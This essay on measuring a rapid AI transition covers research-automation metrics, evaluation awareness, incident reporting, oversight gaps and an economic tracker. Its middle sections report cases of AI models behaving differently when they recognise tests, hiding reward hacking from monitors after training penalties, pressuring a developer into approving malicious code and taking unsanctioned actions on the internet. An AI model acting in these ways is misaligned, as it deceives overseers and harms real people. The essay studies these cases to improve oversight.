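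Staff surveys are the fastest of the five and the least reliable. METR (2026) reviewed a survey that Anthropic had used in its February risk report and found that it gave little evidence about the overall level of risk. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse and poorly framed, and people are bad at answering such questions accurately. The polls that produced the figure of 12 were even less rigorous, because staff voted with emoji in a chat program.

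A better survey question would define the number it asks for. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests defining a fourfold gain as one that would leave the company indifferent between keeping its AI and having every technical employee work four hours in the space of one, without AI. The four hours include meetings, reading and thinking as well as coding. Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that Mythos had produced such a gain. Asking staff to make this comparison would at least stop them from reporting their coding speed instead of their overall productivity. They would still be guessing, so the change between surveys of the same people is more informative than the level in any one survey.

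Chan and colleagues stress that the metrics work best together. If researchers spend less time coding by hand, internal inference grows, and staff report a larger uplift from AI, each change could have another cause, but few causes besides automation would explain all three. A company could also check whether progress is speeding up by tracking what Chan and colleagues call compute efficiency, the yearly fall in the computing power needed to reach a fixed score. This measures the results of research rather than the effort, but the score must still be informative and developers must not have trained specifically for it.

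Most existing tests of AI's research ability measure software engineering. As coding gets easier, choosing the right experiments matters more, because each experiment still uses scarce computing power. If an AI system helped a company pick better ideas to test, raising the success rate from one in ten to one in four, the company would get 2.5 times as many successes from the same chips, even if it wrote code no faster.

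Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Wen and colleagues in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. Testers could extend this by giving people and AI systems the same problem and computing budget and comparing the results. This would not rely on self-reported speedups, and the human results could serve as a fixed comparison for later models. The test would have to use problems whose answers were not yet public, and it would cover only experiments small enough to repeat. A company may get just one attempt at its largest training run, so skill at choosing small experiments is weaker evidence of skill at planning that run.

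## Reading signs of AI risk when systems can recognise tests

An AI system that helps with research could also cheat at it, hide mistakes or act against its developer's instructions. Developers and governments look for signs of this in safety tests, models' written reasoning, incident reports and records of how closely people check AI's work.

These indicators have two problems that electricity meters and price indexes do not. A meter doesn't change how much power a data centre uses, but an AI system may behave differently when it recognises a safety test. The second problem is that the events that matter most, such as people permanently losing control of an AI system, may never have happened before, and nobody can check a warning sign against past AI catastrophes the way economists could check the wartime price index against the price jump of 1946.

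Even a long run of safe results gives limited reassurance. If each test has a chance p of disaster, the chance of seeing none in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which stays above 5% until p reaches about 3/n. After 10,000 tests without a disaster, the chance per use could therefore still be 3 in 10,000, which would mean about 300 disasters in a million real uses. This calculation also assumes that a model behaves in tests as it does in real use.

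### How often models recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is an AI system's recognition that it may be in a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it by showing 12 models transcripts of tests and of real use and asking which were which. Some of the team work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than older ones from the same company.

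The scores depend partly on the transcripts. Every model in the comparison rated conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, as the most like real use. Differences in which model wrote the transcript explained 11% of the variation in ratings. Studies that use different transcripts could therefore rank the same models differently.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not mention it unprompted or act on it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Nayan and colleagues which found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition vary independently. Another study, by Knecht and colleagues, found that models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested.

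Developers and testers often publish how frequently models mention a test. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as intended). Forkast, a news site, reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for developers, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 mentioned such a test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. GPT-5.6 may have recognised fewer tests, or it may have recognised as many but mentioned them less often. For this reason, Li and colleagues treat written mentions as a lower bound on how often models recognise tests, and Anthropic acknowledges that Mythos 5 does not always put its awareness into words.

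Anthropic also looks inside its models for awareness of being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that an investigator reviews each test transcript using tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge scores whether awareness of a test shaped a real choice. The judge found that it did in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema fairly criticises Anthropic for giving little or no indication of how these choices changed. The 43% could be mostly choices that made the model look safer than it is, or mostly choices that made it look worse.

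*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often.

### Better behaviour or better recognition

Suppose a model misbehaves less in safety tests than its predecessor did. It may be a better model, or it may only be better at recognising tests. Let a be the share of tests a model recognises, r its rate of misbehaviour when it recognises one and u its rate when it doesn't. Then

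rate in tests = a × r + (1 − a) × u.

| | Tests recognised (a) | Rate when recognised (r) | Rate when not recognised (u) | Rate in tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 2% | 20% | 16.4% |
| New model, only recognition improved | 80% | 2% | 20% | 5.6% |
| New model, only behaviour improved | 20% | 2% | 6.5% | 5.6% |

The two possible new models have identical test results, but in real use one misbehaves three times as often as the other if neither mistakes its work for a test.

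In July 2026, during an AISI test of hacking ability, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI agree that newer models behaved better, but disagree about whether this was because they were better trained or because they recognised the test.

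To find out whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, an experiment should vary only the cue that the task is a test. This is better than comparing the tests a model recognised with those it didn't, because the recognised tests may also have been cruder or more tempting. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, with and without an opening line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

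| | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The line had a large effect only on the newer model. Fable 5.2 also cheated less without it, but that could be either because it behaves better or because it recognised an obvious trap. It did cheat on an ordinary programming task with an exploitable flaw. peralice ran these tests in a couple of days and calls the results very tentative, but they suggest that the model's good record is at least partly due to it recognising traps.

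OpenAI's results point the other way. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models did worse in tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but correct and incorrect descriptions of what the test measured moved results substantially in opposite directions. For example, a model that thinks a test is about persistence might ignore a warning that it would respect in real work. This may also explain why peralice's line, which mentioned what the benchmark measured, had such an effect.

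Awareness can also lead to bad behaviour when a model decides that nothing in a test is real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the July incident in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model mentions a simulation in its reasoning. This seems right, because a model that wrongly decides in a test that real people are simulated could make the same mistake elsewhere.

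Testers can also avoid most of the cues by starting from real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues kept the beginnings of users' conversations with one OpenAI model and had its unreleased successor write the next reply. The new model showed signs of evaluation awareness about as rarely as in real use. After release, the researchers checked their forecasts against the model's behaviour. Where the frequency of a misbehaviour had changed at least 1.5-fold, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of 13 comparisons, compared with 7 of 13 for tests built from deliberately difficult prompts.

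The forecasts of exact rates were less reliable. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues expected one form of cheating in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but it occurred in 35.2, about 21 times as often. Assuming that each old rate would continue was nearly as accurate as the simulation, which did better in only 11 of 20 categories. The main forecasts also covered single replies in ordinary chats, so they are weak evidence about agents that work for hours.

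A low rate of misbehaviour in tests is more likely to reflect better behaviour than test recognition if the rate stays low when testers change the cues that reveal a test, use realistic tasks and measure real use after release. If the rate rises sharply once those cues are gone, recognition is the more likely explanation.

### A penalty that hid the shortcuts

Developers check models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, such as talk of reward hacking. Reward hacking means earning a good score through a shortcut, for example by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem.

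Google accidentally damaged this indicator in a small training run that was not part of any released model, when a penalty for taking shortcuts was also applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often hacking-related terms appeared, fell by 61%. But signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

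If the 26% rise is a fair measure of the number of shortcuts, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts the model mentioned | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts it did not mention | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement while the problem got worse. This is an example of Goodhart's law. The words had been useful evidence of shortcuts, but then training penalised them. A model can avoid that penalty more easily by leaving the words out than by solving the task honestly, so deception can arise without anyone intending it.

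Talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the penalty could not reach the reasoning, which supports this explanation, but the evidence is still only one small run and one comparison. Dragan and Popa (2026) give the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Avoiding such penalties may not be enough, since AISI's tests suggest that visible reasoning is becoming a less complete record of what models do. This would be part of the wider decline in oversight that Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) describe in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*.

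### When incident reports triple

Incidents outside the laboratory avoid some problems of artificial tests, but the number of reports depends on several things besides how AI systems behave:

reports = uses × incidents per use × share detected × share reported.

Suppose that over two years people give AI agents more tasks, the agents become safer, monitoring improves and a new law requires companies to report more.

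| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent tasks | 10 million | 30 million | × 3 |
| Incidents per million tasks | 20 | 12 | × 0.6 |
| Actual incidents | 200 | 360 | × 1.8 |
| Share detected | 25% | 33% | × 1.33 |
| Share of detected incidents reported | 40% | 50% | × 1.25 |
| Reports | 20 | 60 | × 3 |

Incident reports triple even though incidents per task fall by 40%. A customer deciding whether to trust an agent should look at the rate per task, while a government planning its emergency services should look at the total number of incidents, which rises by 80%, and at how serious they are. If the average incident did half as much damage in the second year, total harm would fall by 10%.

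The share of incidents detected is the hardest number to obtain, but two independent searches can provide a rough estimate. Suppose monitoring finds 60 incidents, a later audit of the same tasks finds 40, and 20 are on both lists. The audit found a third of the incidents on monitoring's list. If it also found a third of all incidents, there were about 120 in total, and the two searches together missed about 40. The estimated total will be too low if both searches tend to find the same obvious cases.

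Anthropic did something like this in 2026 after its models had reached the open internet during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be simulations. Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts that an initial scan had flagged. The review found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. This is some evidence that few similar incidents remain undiscovered, but the initial scan looked for signs of internet access, so the review provides little evidence about other kinds of misbehaviour.

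Dividing four by 9.2 million would not give a useful risk estimate either, because most of those runs may have offered no comparable opportunity to cause harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives a better denominator for the AISI incident. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval is about 11% to 35%. This rate applies only to the conditions of those runs, in which the model had internet access and lacked its usual safeguards against hacking.

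UK AISI then tightened controls on internet access and began monitoring tests as they run, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Tighter controls give models fewer opportunities to cause harm, and monitoring should catch more of the remaining attempts. A later count alone therefore cannot show whether models have become safer.

New laws will also change incident counts. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large AI developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours. New York's official count will start from zero, whatever happens to the actual number of incidents. When a developer's revenue passes the threshold, the state will start counting incidents it would have excluded the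 year before, and adding the two states' totals may count the same incident twice. The shorter deadline should make the figures more timely, but early counts may need more revision because companies will have had less time to investigate. Companies may also leave out near misses that do not meet the legal definition, even though these could be the most useful warnings of an event that has never happened.

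### Is human oversight keeping up?

People can catch some dangerous behaviour before it causes an incident if they have the time and knowledge to check what AI systems do. Chan and colleagues define the oversight gap as the oversight that AI research needs minus the oversight it actually gets. Suppose a company's agents produce 200 pieces of work a week that need careful review, and staff properly review 150. A year later the agents produce 1,000 such pieces a week and staff properly review 250. Reviews have risen by two-thirds, but the gap has grown from 50 to 750 pieces a week.

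Automation could also narrow the gap. Agents leave detailed logs, AI tools can help people check them, and researchers who no longer write code have more time for reviewing. But those researchers may gradually lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot mistakes. Three of the metrics that Chan and colleagues propose would help show which effect is larger.

One indicator is how much a company uses AI in high-stakes decisions, such as whether to release a model. More use increases the need for oversight. The measure depends on what the company regards as high-stakes, and its records may name a person as the decision-maker even if they approved an AI recommendation without understanding it.

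Another indicator is a regular review of defects that people or automated checks missed, recording how serious each was and how long it went unnoticed. These reviews provide direct evidence of failed oversight, but recent work will look better than it is because some of its defects have not surfaced yet. If defects surface at a steady rate after an average of six months, 39% will be known after three months and 86% after a year. Companies should therefore compare batches of work at the same age, for example by counting the defects found in each batch within three months.

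The last indicator is the number of subversion incidents, in which AI systems undermine the research process, perhaps by sabotaging an experiment. A count of zero may mean that nothing happened or that nobody noticed. Companies can estimate how much their monitoring misses by directing an AI system to attempt sabotage and checking how often the monitors catch it. If the monitors catch 18 of 20 attempts, a low count is more credible, though real attempts might be better hidden.

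Chan and colleagues see particular reason to worry if AI takes part in more high-stakes decisions while reviews find more missed defects.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) object in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that nobody has said what value of such a metric would be too high. Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on automation and on how often staff intervene, but neither has proposed a level that would trigger limits. Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August 2026, meaning that it completed most of a task while a person supervised and approved the result. The figure doesn't show whether that person understood the work.

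Their alternative is an oral examination in which an independent auditor picks a piece of research and asks the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they can't explain it, work that depends on it stops until they can. This usefully specifies what happens after a bad result, but the auditor still has to decide how much understanding is enough, and a team can understand its work and still be wrong about its risks. Choosing a fixed limit also has drawbacks. Bodkin and colleagues quote an AI researcher who warned that the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the danger that motivated it. Still, the lack of an agreed limit is a reason to set a provisional one and keep collecting the numbers.

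### Who can provide the evidence

Developers have the most information, because they can examine unreleased models, internal activity and millions of real conversations. But they choose what to publish, and they benefit if their models look safe, so their admissions deserve more weight than their reassurances. Google, for example, had little to gain from revealing that a penalty had led a model to hide its shortcuts. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) also acknowledges that fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits each have weaknesses.

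Outside assessors have less reason to protect a company's reputation, but the value of their work depends on what they can see and publish. The public version of METR's assessment of Anthropic omits most of its most informative evidence. A voluntary standard called AEF-1 sets conditions for assessors' independence and for access to models, data and documents, but Bodkin and colleagues point out that it does not require access to the underlying code or the people who wrote it. Brundage and colleagues propose a stricter scheme with four levels of assurance. From the second level up, auditors would have deep access for months and could interview staff. When an assessor has limited access, finding a serious problem is still strong evidence, but finding nothing may only mean that they could not look in the right place.

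Public data let anyone repeat a test without a company's permission. Williams and colleagues ran simulations based on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and got forecasts that were weaker than those from OpenAI's own data but still informative. Public tests such as peralice's can appear within days of a model's release. Outsiders can use them to check a developer's claims about released models, but not to learn how an unreleased model behaves inside the company.

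## Building a set of indicators and keeping it readable

Anyone who has to act during a rapid transition will need several indicators, because each one answers a narrow question and most will fail at some point. They will also need a plan for noticing the failures and replacing the measures concerned. A workable plan has six steps:

1. Name the decision and the target.
2. Choose indicators that fail for different reasons.
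3. Write down what each reading would mean before seeing it.
4. Record an old measure and its replacement together for a while.
5. Set conditions for retiring a measure.
6. Protect the collection of the data.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's Transformation Tracker (formerly the Takeoff Tracker) is a good case for trying these steps. It combines 12 American economic series, and the lab has published its rule for scoring them.

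### Which decision, and which target?

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, matches different decisions to different evidence. Security policy should follow what models have been shown to do, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone sells it. Retraining and unemployment support can follow observed job losses and wages. Public investment in research shouldn't wait for either kind of evidence. A single index of "AI progress" would be a poor guide for the first two decisions, since abilities and job losses may appear years apart.

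The tracker is designed to detect explosive growth driven by AI, in which machines replace people well enough that adding machines alone can sustain growth. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab chose direct measures of economic effects and left out earlier but more speculative signs. This makes the tracker more useful for confirming that a transformation is under way than for warning that one is coming.

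### From Nordhaus's six tests to twelve series

The tracker starts from six tests that William Nordhaus set out in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), of which the lab kept three. Nordhaus defined a singularity as a point after which advances in computing make economic growth accelerate sharply, and he concluded that it was not near.

| Nordhaus's test | In the tracker? | Reason for dropping it |
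|---|---|---|
| Capital substitutes easily for labour (an elasticity above 1) | No | Hard to estimate promptly and consistently |
| Productivity growth rises | Yes | |
| The capital share rises | Yes | |
| Capital grows faster than output, perhaps ever faster | No | The ratio could move either way |
| Information capital becomes a larger part of all capital | Yes | |
| More productivity growth escapes the national accounts | No | No regularly updated estimate, though GDP-B may supply one |

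The ratio of capital to output is ambiguous because it may rise at first, if companies build many data centres before those centres raise output much, and fall later, if each machine produces far more than before.

Dropping the elasticity leaves out what Nordhaus regarded as the key question and, as Jones and Liu showed, makes a rising capital share hard to interpret. The lab is probably right that nobody can estimate the elasticity every month, but even a rough estimate every few years would help readers interpret the remaining series.

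The lab then added measures of its own. The least familiar is the network-adjusted capital share, which is the share of spending on a product that goes to owners of capital anywhere in its supply chain. If a buyer pays $100 for a server, the assembler might spend $60 on parts and keep $40, half of which goes to owners of capital. If $45 of the $60 eventually goes to owners of capital further down the chain, they receive $65 in total, and the network-adjusted share is 65%. At 100%, machines would be making machines without anyone in the supply chain earning a wage.

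These were the readings on 1 July 2026.

| Group | Series | Evidence of transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | Output | Neutral |
| | Total factor productivity | Neutral |
| | Labour productivity | Neutral |
| Income | Capital share | Strong |
| | Network-adjusted capital share, electronics | Neutral |
| | Network-adjusted capital share, highest of any sector | Neutral |
| Information capital | Information equipment as a share of business equipment | Mild |
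| | Software as a share of software and research | Mild |
| | Software and research as a share of business assets | Strong |
| Energy | Primary energy use | Neutral |
| | Electricity generation | Mild |
| Finance | Ten-year real interest rate | Mild |

That makes six neutral readings, four mild and two strong. The June page had seven neutral, three mild and two strong. The interest rate moved from neutral to mild, although the lab still described it as elevated but not decisively outside its historical range. A small movement near the edge of a band can change the tally.

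### Twelve series, about five kinds of evidence

Adding indicators helps only if they don't all fail together. If three indicators each have a 20% chance of giving a false signal for unrelated reasons, the chance that all three are wrong at once is 0.8% (0.2³). If one shared fault causes all their false signals, the chance is 20%.

All three growth series in the tracker depend on the same estimates of real output, so a deflator that misses falling AI prices could make all three too low. The shares in the income and information groups are a sensible complement because they are ratios of money values. In an earlier version of his paper, Nordhaus (2015) considered tests of this kind largely immune to errors in price indexes.

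Shares measured by value can stay flat even when quantities grow, because prices may fall. If a country doubles its stock of computers while their price halves, information equipment is the same share of all equipment as before. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), this share fell between 2000 and 2015, while computing power grew enormously, and has only recently returned to its early-2000s level.

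Some series could score mild or strong by chance. Each has a 20% chance of doing so even if nothing has changed since 2010. If the 12 series were independent, an average of 2.4 would score that high, and six or more would do so about 2% of the time. Six did, but the lab's notes describe the two strong ones as continuing a long upward trend. Among the other ten, four score above neutral. Chance alone would produce four or more about 12% of the time, and more often if the series tend to move together. This calculation supports the lab's view that there is no decisive evidence of transformation.

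### How an old trend becomes strong evidence

The lab wrote its scoring rule down in advance, which makes it possible to test. It works as follows.

- Put every series in a form where higher values point towards transformation. A share p becomes ln(p/(1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit.
- Fit a straight trend to the data up to 2019, usually from 1997, allowing for deviations that persist from one period to the next.
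- Simulate many possible paths after 2019, including the uncertainty in the fitted trend. Centre these paths on the trend's value in 2010, as if the trend had gone flat that year.
- Compare the latest one-year average with the simulated ones. A value at or above the 95th percentile is strong evidence, one from the 80th to the 95th is mild, and one at or below the 20th is contradictory. Anything else is neutral.

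Holding the trend flat from 2010 has large effects, as the three made-up series below show. All three were at 30 in 2010, and their yearly averages typically differ from the trend by about 1 point. So under the lab's rule, a rise of about 0.8 points since 2010 is mild evidence and a rise of 1.6 is strong evidence. The last column instead compares each series with its pre-2010 trend, extended to 2026.

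| Path | 2019 | 2026 | Lab's rule | Against the extended trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises 0.3 a year throughout | 32.7 | 34.8 | Strong | Neutral |
| Flat until 2019, then rises | 30.0 | 31.2 | Mild | Mild |
| Falls 0.3 a year until 2019, then recovers | 27.3 | 30.0 | Neutral | Strong |

Nothing about the first series has changed in decades, yet it gets the highest score. The third has reversed direction and scores as neutral.

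The Stanford Digital Economy Lab did this deliberately. It required a falling series to regain its earlier level before counting as evidence, and it counts the continuation of a long rise as evidence too. That is defensible if transformation is a gradual process that began with ordinary computers, but then the score can't show whether AI has changed anything. Nordhaus found that the American capital share was already rising by nearly half a percentage point a year after 2000, in data that ended in 2013. He noted that some analysts attributed a substantial part of the rise to mismeasurement or housing, so his figure is probably an upper bound. Publishing both scores would let readers distinguish a high level from a new break.

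A forecaster can also write down how likely each reading would be with and without a transformation. They might think there is a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) that one is under way, and that the capital share would have a 95% chance of continuing to rise if it is and an 80% chance if it isn't. Seeing another rise would multiply the odds by 95/80, which would raise their estimate to only 23%.

Two years of output growth above 5% would be far more informative. If such growth has a 30% chance of occurring with a transformation under way and a 1% chance without one, seeing it raises the estimated probability of a transformation to 88%. Not seeing it lowers the estimate only to 15%, because most transformations would not have produced such growth yet. These probabilities are guesses, but writing them down shows which readings could change someone's mind and prevents people from choosing an interpretation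 after seeing the result.

### Joining an old series to a new one

When a measure starts to fail, its replacement needs an overlap period in which both are recorded. The overlap gives a ratio for converting one into the other. If the translation ministry replaces its survey of agencies with an index built from software records, it might get one of these two results.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
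|---|---|---|---|
| Old survey | 100 | 120 | ended |
| New index, case A | 50 | 60 | 90 |
| Old ÷ new, case A | 2 | 2 | |
| New index, case B | 50 | 90 | 162 |
| Old ÷ new, case B | 2 | 1.33 | |

In case A, the ratio is steady, so multiplying the new index by 2 gives a continuous series of 100, 120 and 180. In case B, the value for year 3 depends on where the ministry joins the series. It is 324 using the ratio from year 1 and 216 using the ratio from year 2. Averaging these values would hide the fact that the old and new indexes measure different things. The new index may include machine translations that nobody reads. The ministry should publish two separate series and explain the break.

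With only one year of overlap, the ministry couldn't have told these cases apart. A steady ratio is also weak evidence if neither series changed during the overlap, or if the technology changed afterwards. Fast-moving measures can need a shorter overlap. Two AI benchmarks may both change a lot in six months, while two annual surveys of firms may take several years to do so.

Following a fixed group avoids some joins but creates other gaps. For its employment data, the lab follows 25,000 firms that used the payroll company ADP throughout a five-year period. Firms that enter or leave can't distort the trend, but the sample misses start-ups that have relied on AI from the beginning and older firms they put out of business.

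### When to stop using a measure

An organisation should set the conditions for retiring a measure before it knows which result it would prefer. Those conditions should be about how well the measure works. For example, it could retire a test when the best systems from three developers score within the margin of error of the maximum, or a survey when a physical count differs by more than a fifth from the quantity the survey implies. It should not retire a measure just because the figure no longer looks plausible, since a reading may look implausible precisely when the world has changed.

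Some faults can be detected without looking at the score. Sarma and colleagues describe a check by Deng and colleagues on MMLU, an exam benchmark, in which GPT-4 correctly guessed a missing answer option 57% of the time. This suggests the model may have seen the questions before.

Work on replacing a benchmark has to begin early. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years of release. If building a successor takes a year and the overlap between the two takes six months, work on the successor must start within six months of the old benchmark's release, when the old one will still look too hard.

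### The October that nobody can measure again

Because of a government shutdown, the Bureau of Labor Statistics collected no survey prices in October 2025 and issued no consumer price report for that month, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Shutdown Leaves Gaps in October 2026 Inflation Comparisons* (2026). An annual inflation rate for October 2026 divides that month's index by the one for October 2025, which doesn't exist. The Rational Moderate's *Why October Has No 12-Month Inflation Rate This Year* (2026) explains that the bureau therefore left the annual change for the overall index and most other series out of its November 2026 release.

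Sending staff back to the shops would not help, because they would find today's prices. A statistics office can estimate the missing month from the months on either side, but this assumes that nothing unusual happened in between. If the index was 100.0 in September 2025 and 100.6 in November, the estimate for October is the midpoint, 100.3. With an index of 103.5 in October 2026, annual inflation comes out at 3.2%. If the index had jumped to 100.8 in October 2025 and then eased, the correct rate would be 2.7%.

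Some AI measurements can't be repeated either. Outsiders can't run a new test on a model after its developer withdraws it. Once every programmer in a field uses AI, researchers can't go back and time the same people before they adopted it. Organisations can save material such as full test transcripts, old models and raw survey answers so that future researchers can apply better methods to it.

A government could fund its core price and employment surveys several years ahead so that a budget dispute doesn't interrupt them. A second collector would help where one company controls the data, as ADP does with the payroll records. A sponsor's access to an indicator's data or test problems also needs limits. Sarma and colleagues recount that OpenAI funded the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems, and that the mathematicians who contributed to it learned this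 only when OpenAI announced a model's results.

### Policies that start at a set reading

Trammell proposes agreeing on policies in advance, partly to settle political disputes. Some people want a basic income now because they expect wages to fall, and others object that wages haven't fallen. Trammell suggests that both sides might accept a law that begins scaling up payments only if the capital share passes 80%. People who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous could make a similar bargain over safety rules.

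It is hard to choose the level of the capital share that should trigger the payments. In a simulation in Nordhaus's 2015 paper, output is already growing by about 20% a year when the share reaches 80%, so payments triggered at 80% would start late in the transition. But if the share kept rising at the pace he measured after 2000, it would pass 50% in the mid-2030s even without a transformation. A trigger based on how fast the share rises might work better. At that pace it rises by about 1 percentage point in two years, so a rise of 4 points in two years would indicate a break from the trend.

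Sarma and colleagues also want concrete triggers, but mainly as occasions for rethinking a plan. One of their examples is AI that completes software projects lasting several weeks by itself, and another is AI automating more than half of AI research. Either would undermine plans that assume slow progress. They also give reasons for caution:

- The best data on AI's part in AI research belong to the companies, whose staff have reasons to emphasise it.
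- More automation may only be what keeps research moving at its present pace, as ideas become harder to find.
- If abilities advance very quickly, there may be no time to observe, reconsider and then act.
- Unemployment insurance and retraining take years of legislation and administration to expand, so a government has to build the capacity before the trigger fires.

To be usable as a trigger, their software example needs to specify the tasks, the success rate and the organisation that runs the test. At its recent pace, METR's time horizon could pass two working weeks by the spring of 2027. But that would mean 50% success on tasks with checkable answers, and an official who required 95% success on a company's own projects might wait much longer.

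A trigger also gives people a reason to manipulate the indicator. In an economy with a national income of $30 trillion, relabelling $150 billion of dividends as salaries for owner-managers would lower the capital share by half a point. If a programme worth $3 trillion a year started in full when the capital share reached 80%, that half-point could delay the whole programme. If the programme instead grew evenly from nothing at 80% to full size at 100%, the same relabelling would reduce it by only $75 billion a year. Trammell's gradual version is therefore less vulnerable to manipulation than a sudden start, though not immune.

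Pressure to meet goals can also keep an indicator on its trend. The chip industry based its plans on Gordon Moore's observation that computer chips were improving steadily, and Moore called the observation more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy. Trends in AI may similarly be steady partly because companies use them to set goals.

Requiring different kinds of evidence to agree protects against both manipulation and chance. If a policy started whenever any one of 12 independent series passed its 95th percentile, there would be a 46% chance of a false start at any given reading even if nothing had changed (1 − 0.95¹²). A better rule might require a sharp rise in the capital share, a fall in employment among people aged 25 to 54 and an independent test of AI's abilities. Waiting for all three would delay action, so cheap and reversible steps, such as ordering a review, should need less evidence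 than expensive ones.

### Reading the evidence of late 2026

Measures of capability and computing are rising very fast, but most national statistics look ordinary. Unemployment is 4.0%, and the tracker's three growth series were neutral in July. The July reading is five months old, and time horizons grow about 2.6-fold in that period at their current rate.

A change in employment is visible in one small group, workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. In the ADP sample, their jobs shrank by 3.8% a year between November 2022 and April 2026, while jobs for workers of the same age in the least exposed occupations grew by 2.0% a year. The gap between the two groups is now about 18%, but people aged 22 to 25 made up only 7.4% of the sample. Across all ages, jobs grew by 1.1% a year in the most exposed occupations and 2.0% in the least exposed.

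AI may not be the cause of the decline in junior hiring. The lab cites newer work by Humlum and Vestergaard, who found the same age pattern in Denmark but no link to whether firms encouraged their staff to use AI. Lambert and Schindler attribute the decline to remote work.

Productivity is disputed as well. In Fortune (2026), Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, estimates that American productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the 1.4% average of the past decade. He believes that firms are starting to benefit from earlier investment in AI. His lab's tracker nevertheless rates labour productivity as neutral. The estimate and the rating are compatible because one year at 2.7% is not unusual. Growth averaged 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004. Stanford HAI (2026), the university's institute for human-centred AI, finds measurable gains in narrow tasks but early and mixed evidence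 for the whole economy.

At least six explanations could reconcile fast progress in AI with flat national figures.

| Explanation | Observation that would support it over the others |
|---|---|
| AI does too little of the economy's work so far | Time diaries show AI in use for only a small share of working hours, with gains in proportion |
| Firms have not reorganised around AI | Among firms with the same tools, those that changed how they work pull ahead, more so each year |
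| National accounts miss the output | Counts of finished work, such as valid wills, rise much faster than official output in the same trade |
| Tests exaggerate useful ability | Experienced staff grade AI's results on real work no higher as test scores rise |
| Other steps hold output back | Automated steps speed up, but queues grow at the steps that people still do |
| Something else is offsetting the gains | Productivity falls in trades that hardly use AI while it rises in those that use it heavily |

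The small scale of the gains could alone explain much of why they are hard to see in productivity data. If AI halves the time needed for 5% of all work, the economy saves 2.5% of its hours, and output per hour rises by 2.6%. Spread over three years, that is less than 0.9 points a year, which is easy to miss because the series varies so much. Slow reorganisation is also a plausible explanation, and the large gap between benchmark horizons and company data suggests that tests exaggerate useful ability. Unmeasured output is a weaker explanation for now, because nobody has shown that there is enough of it.

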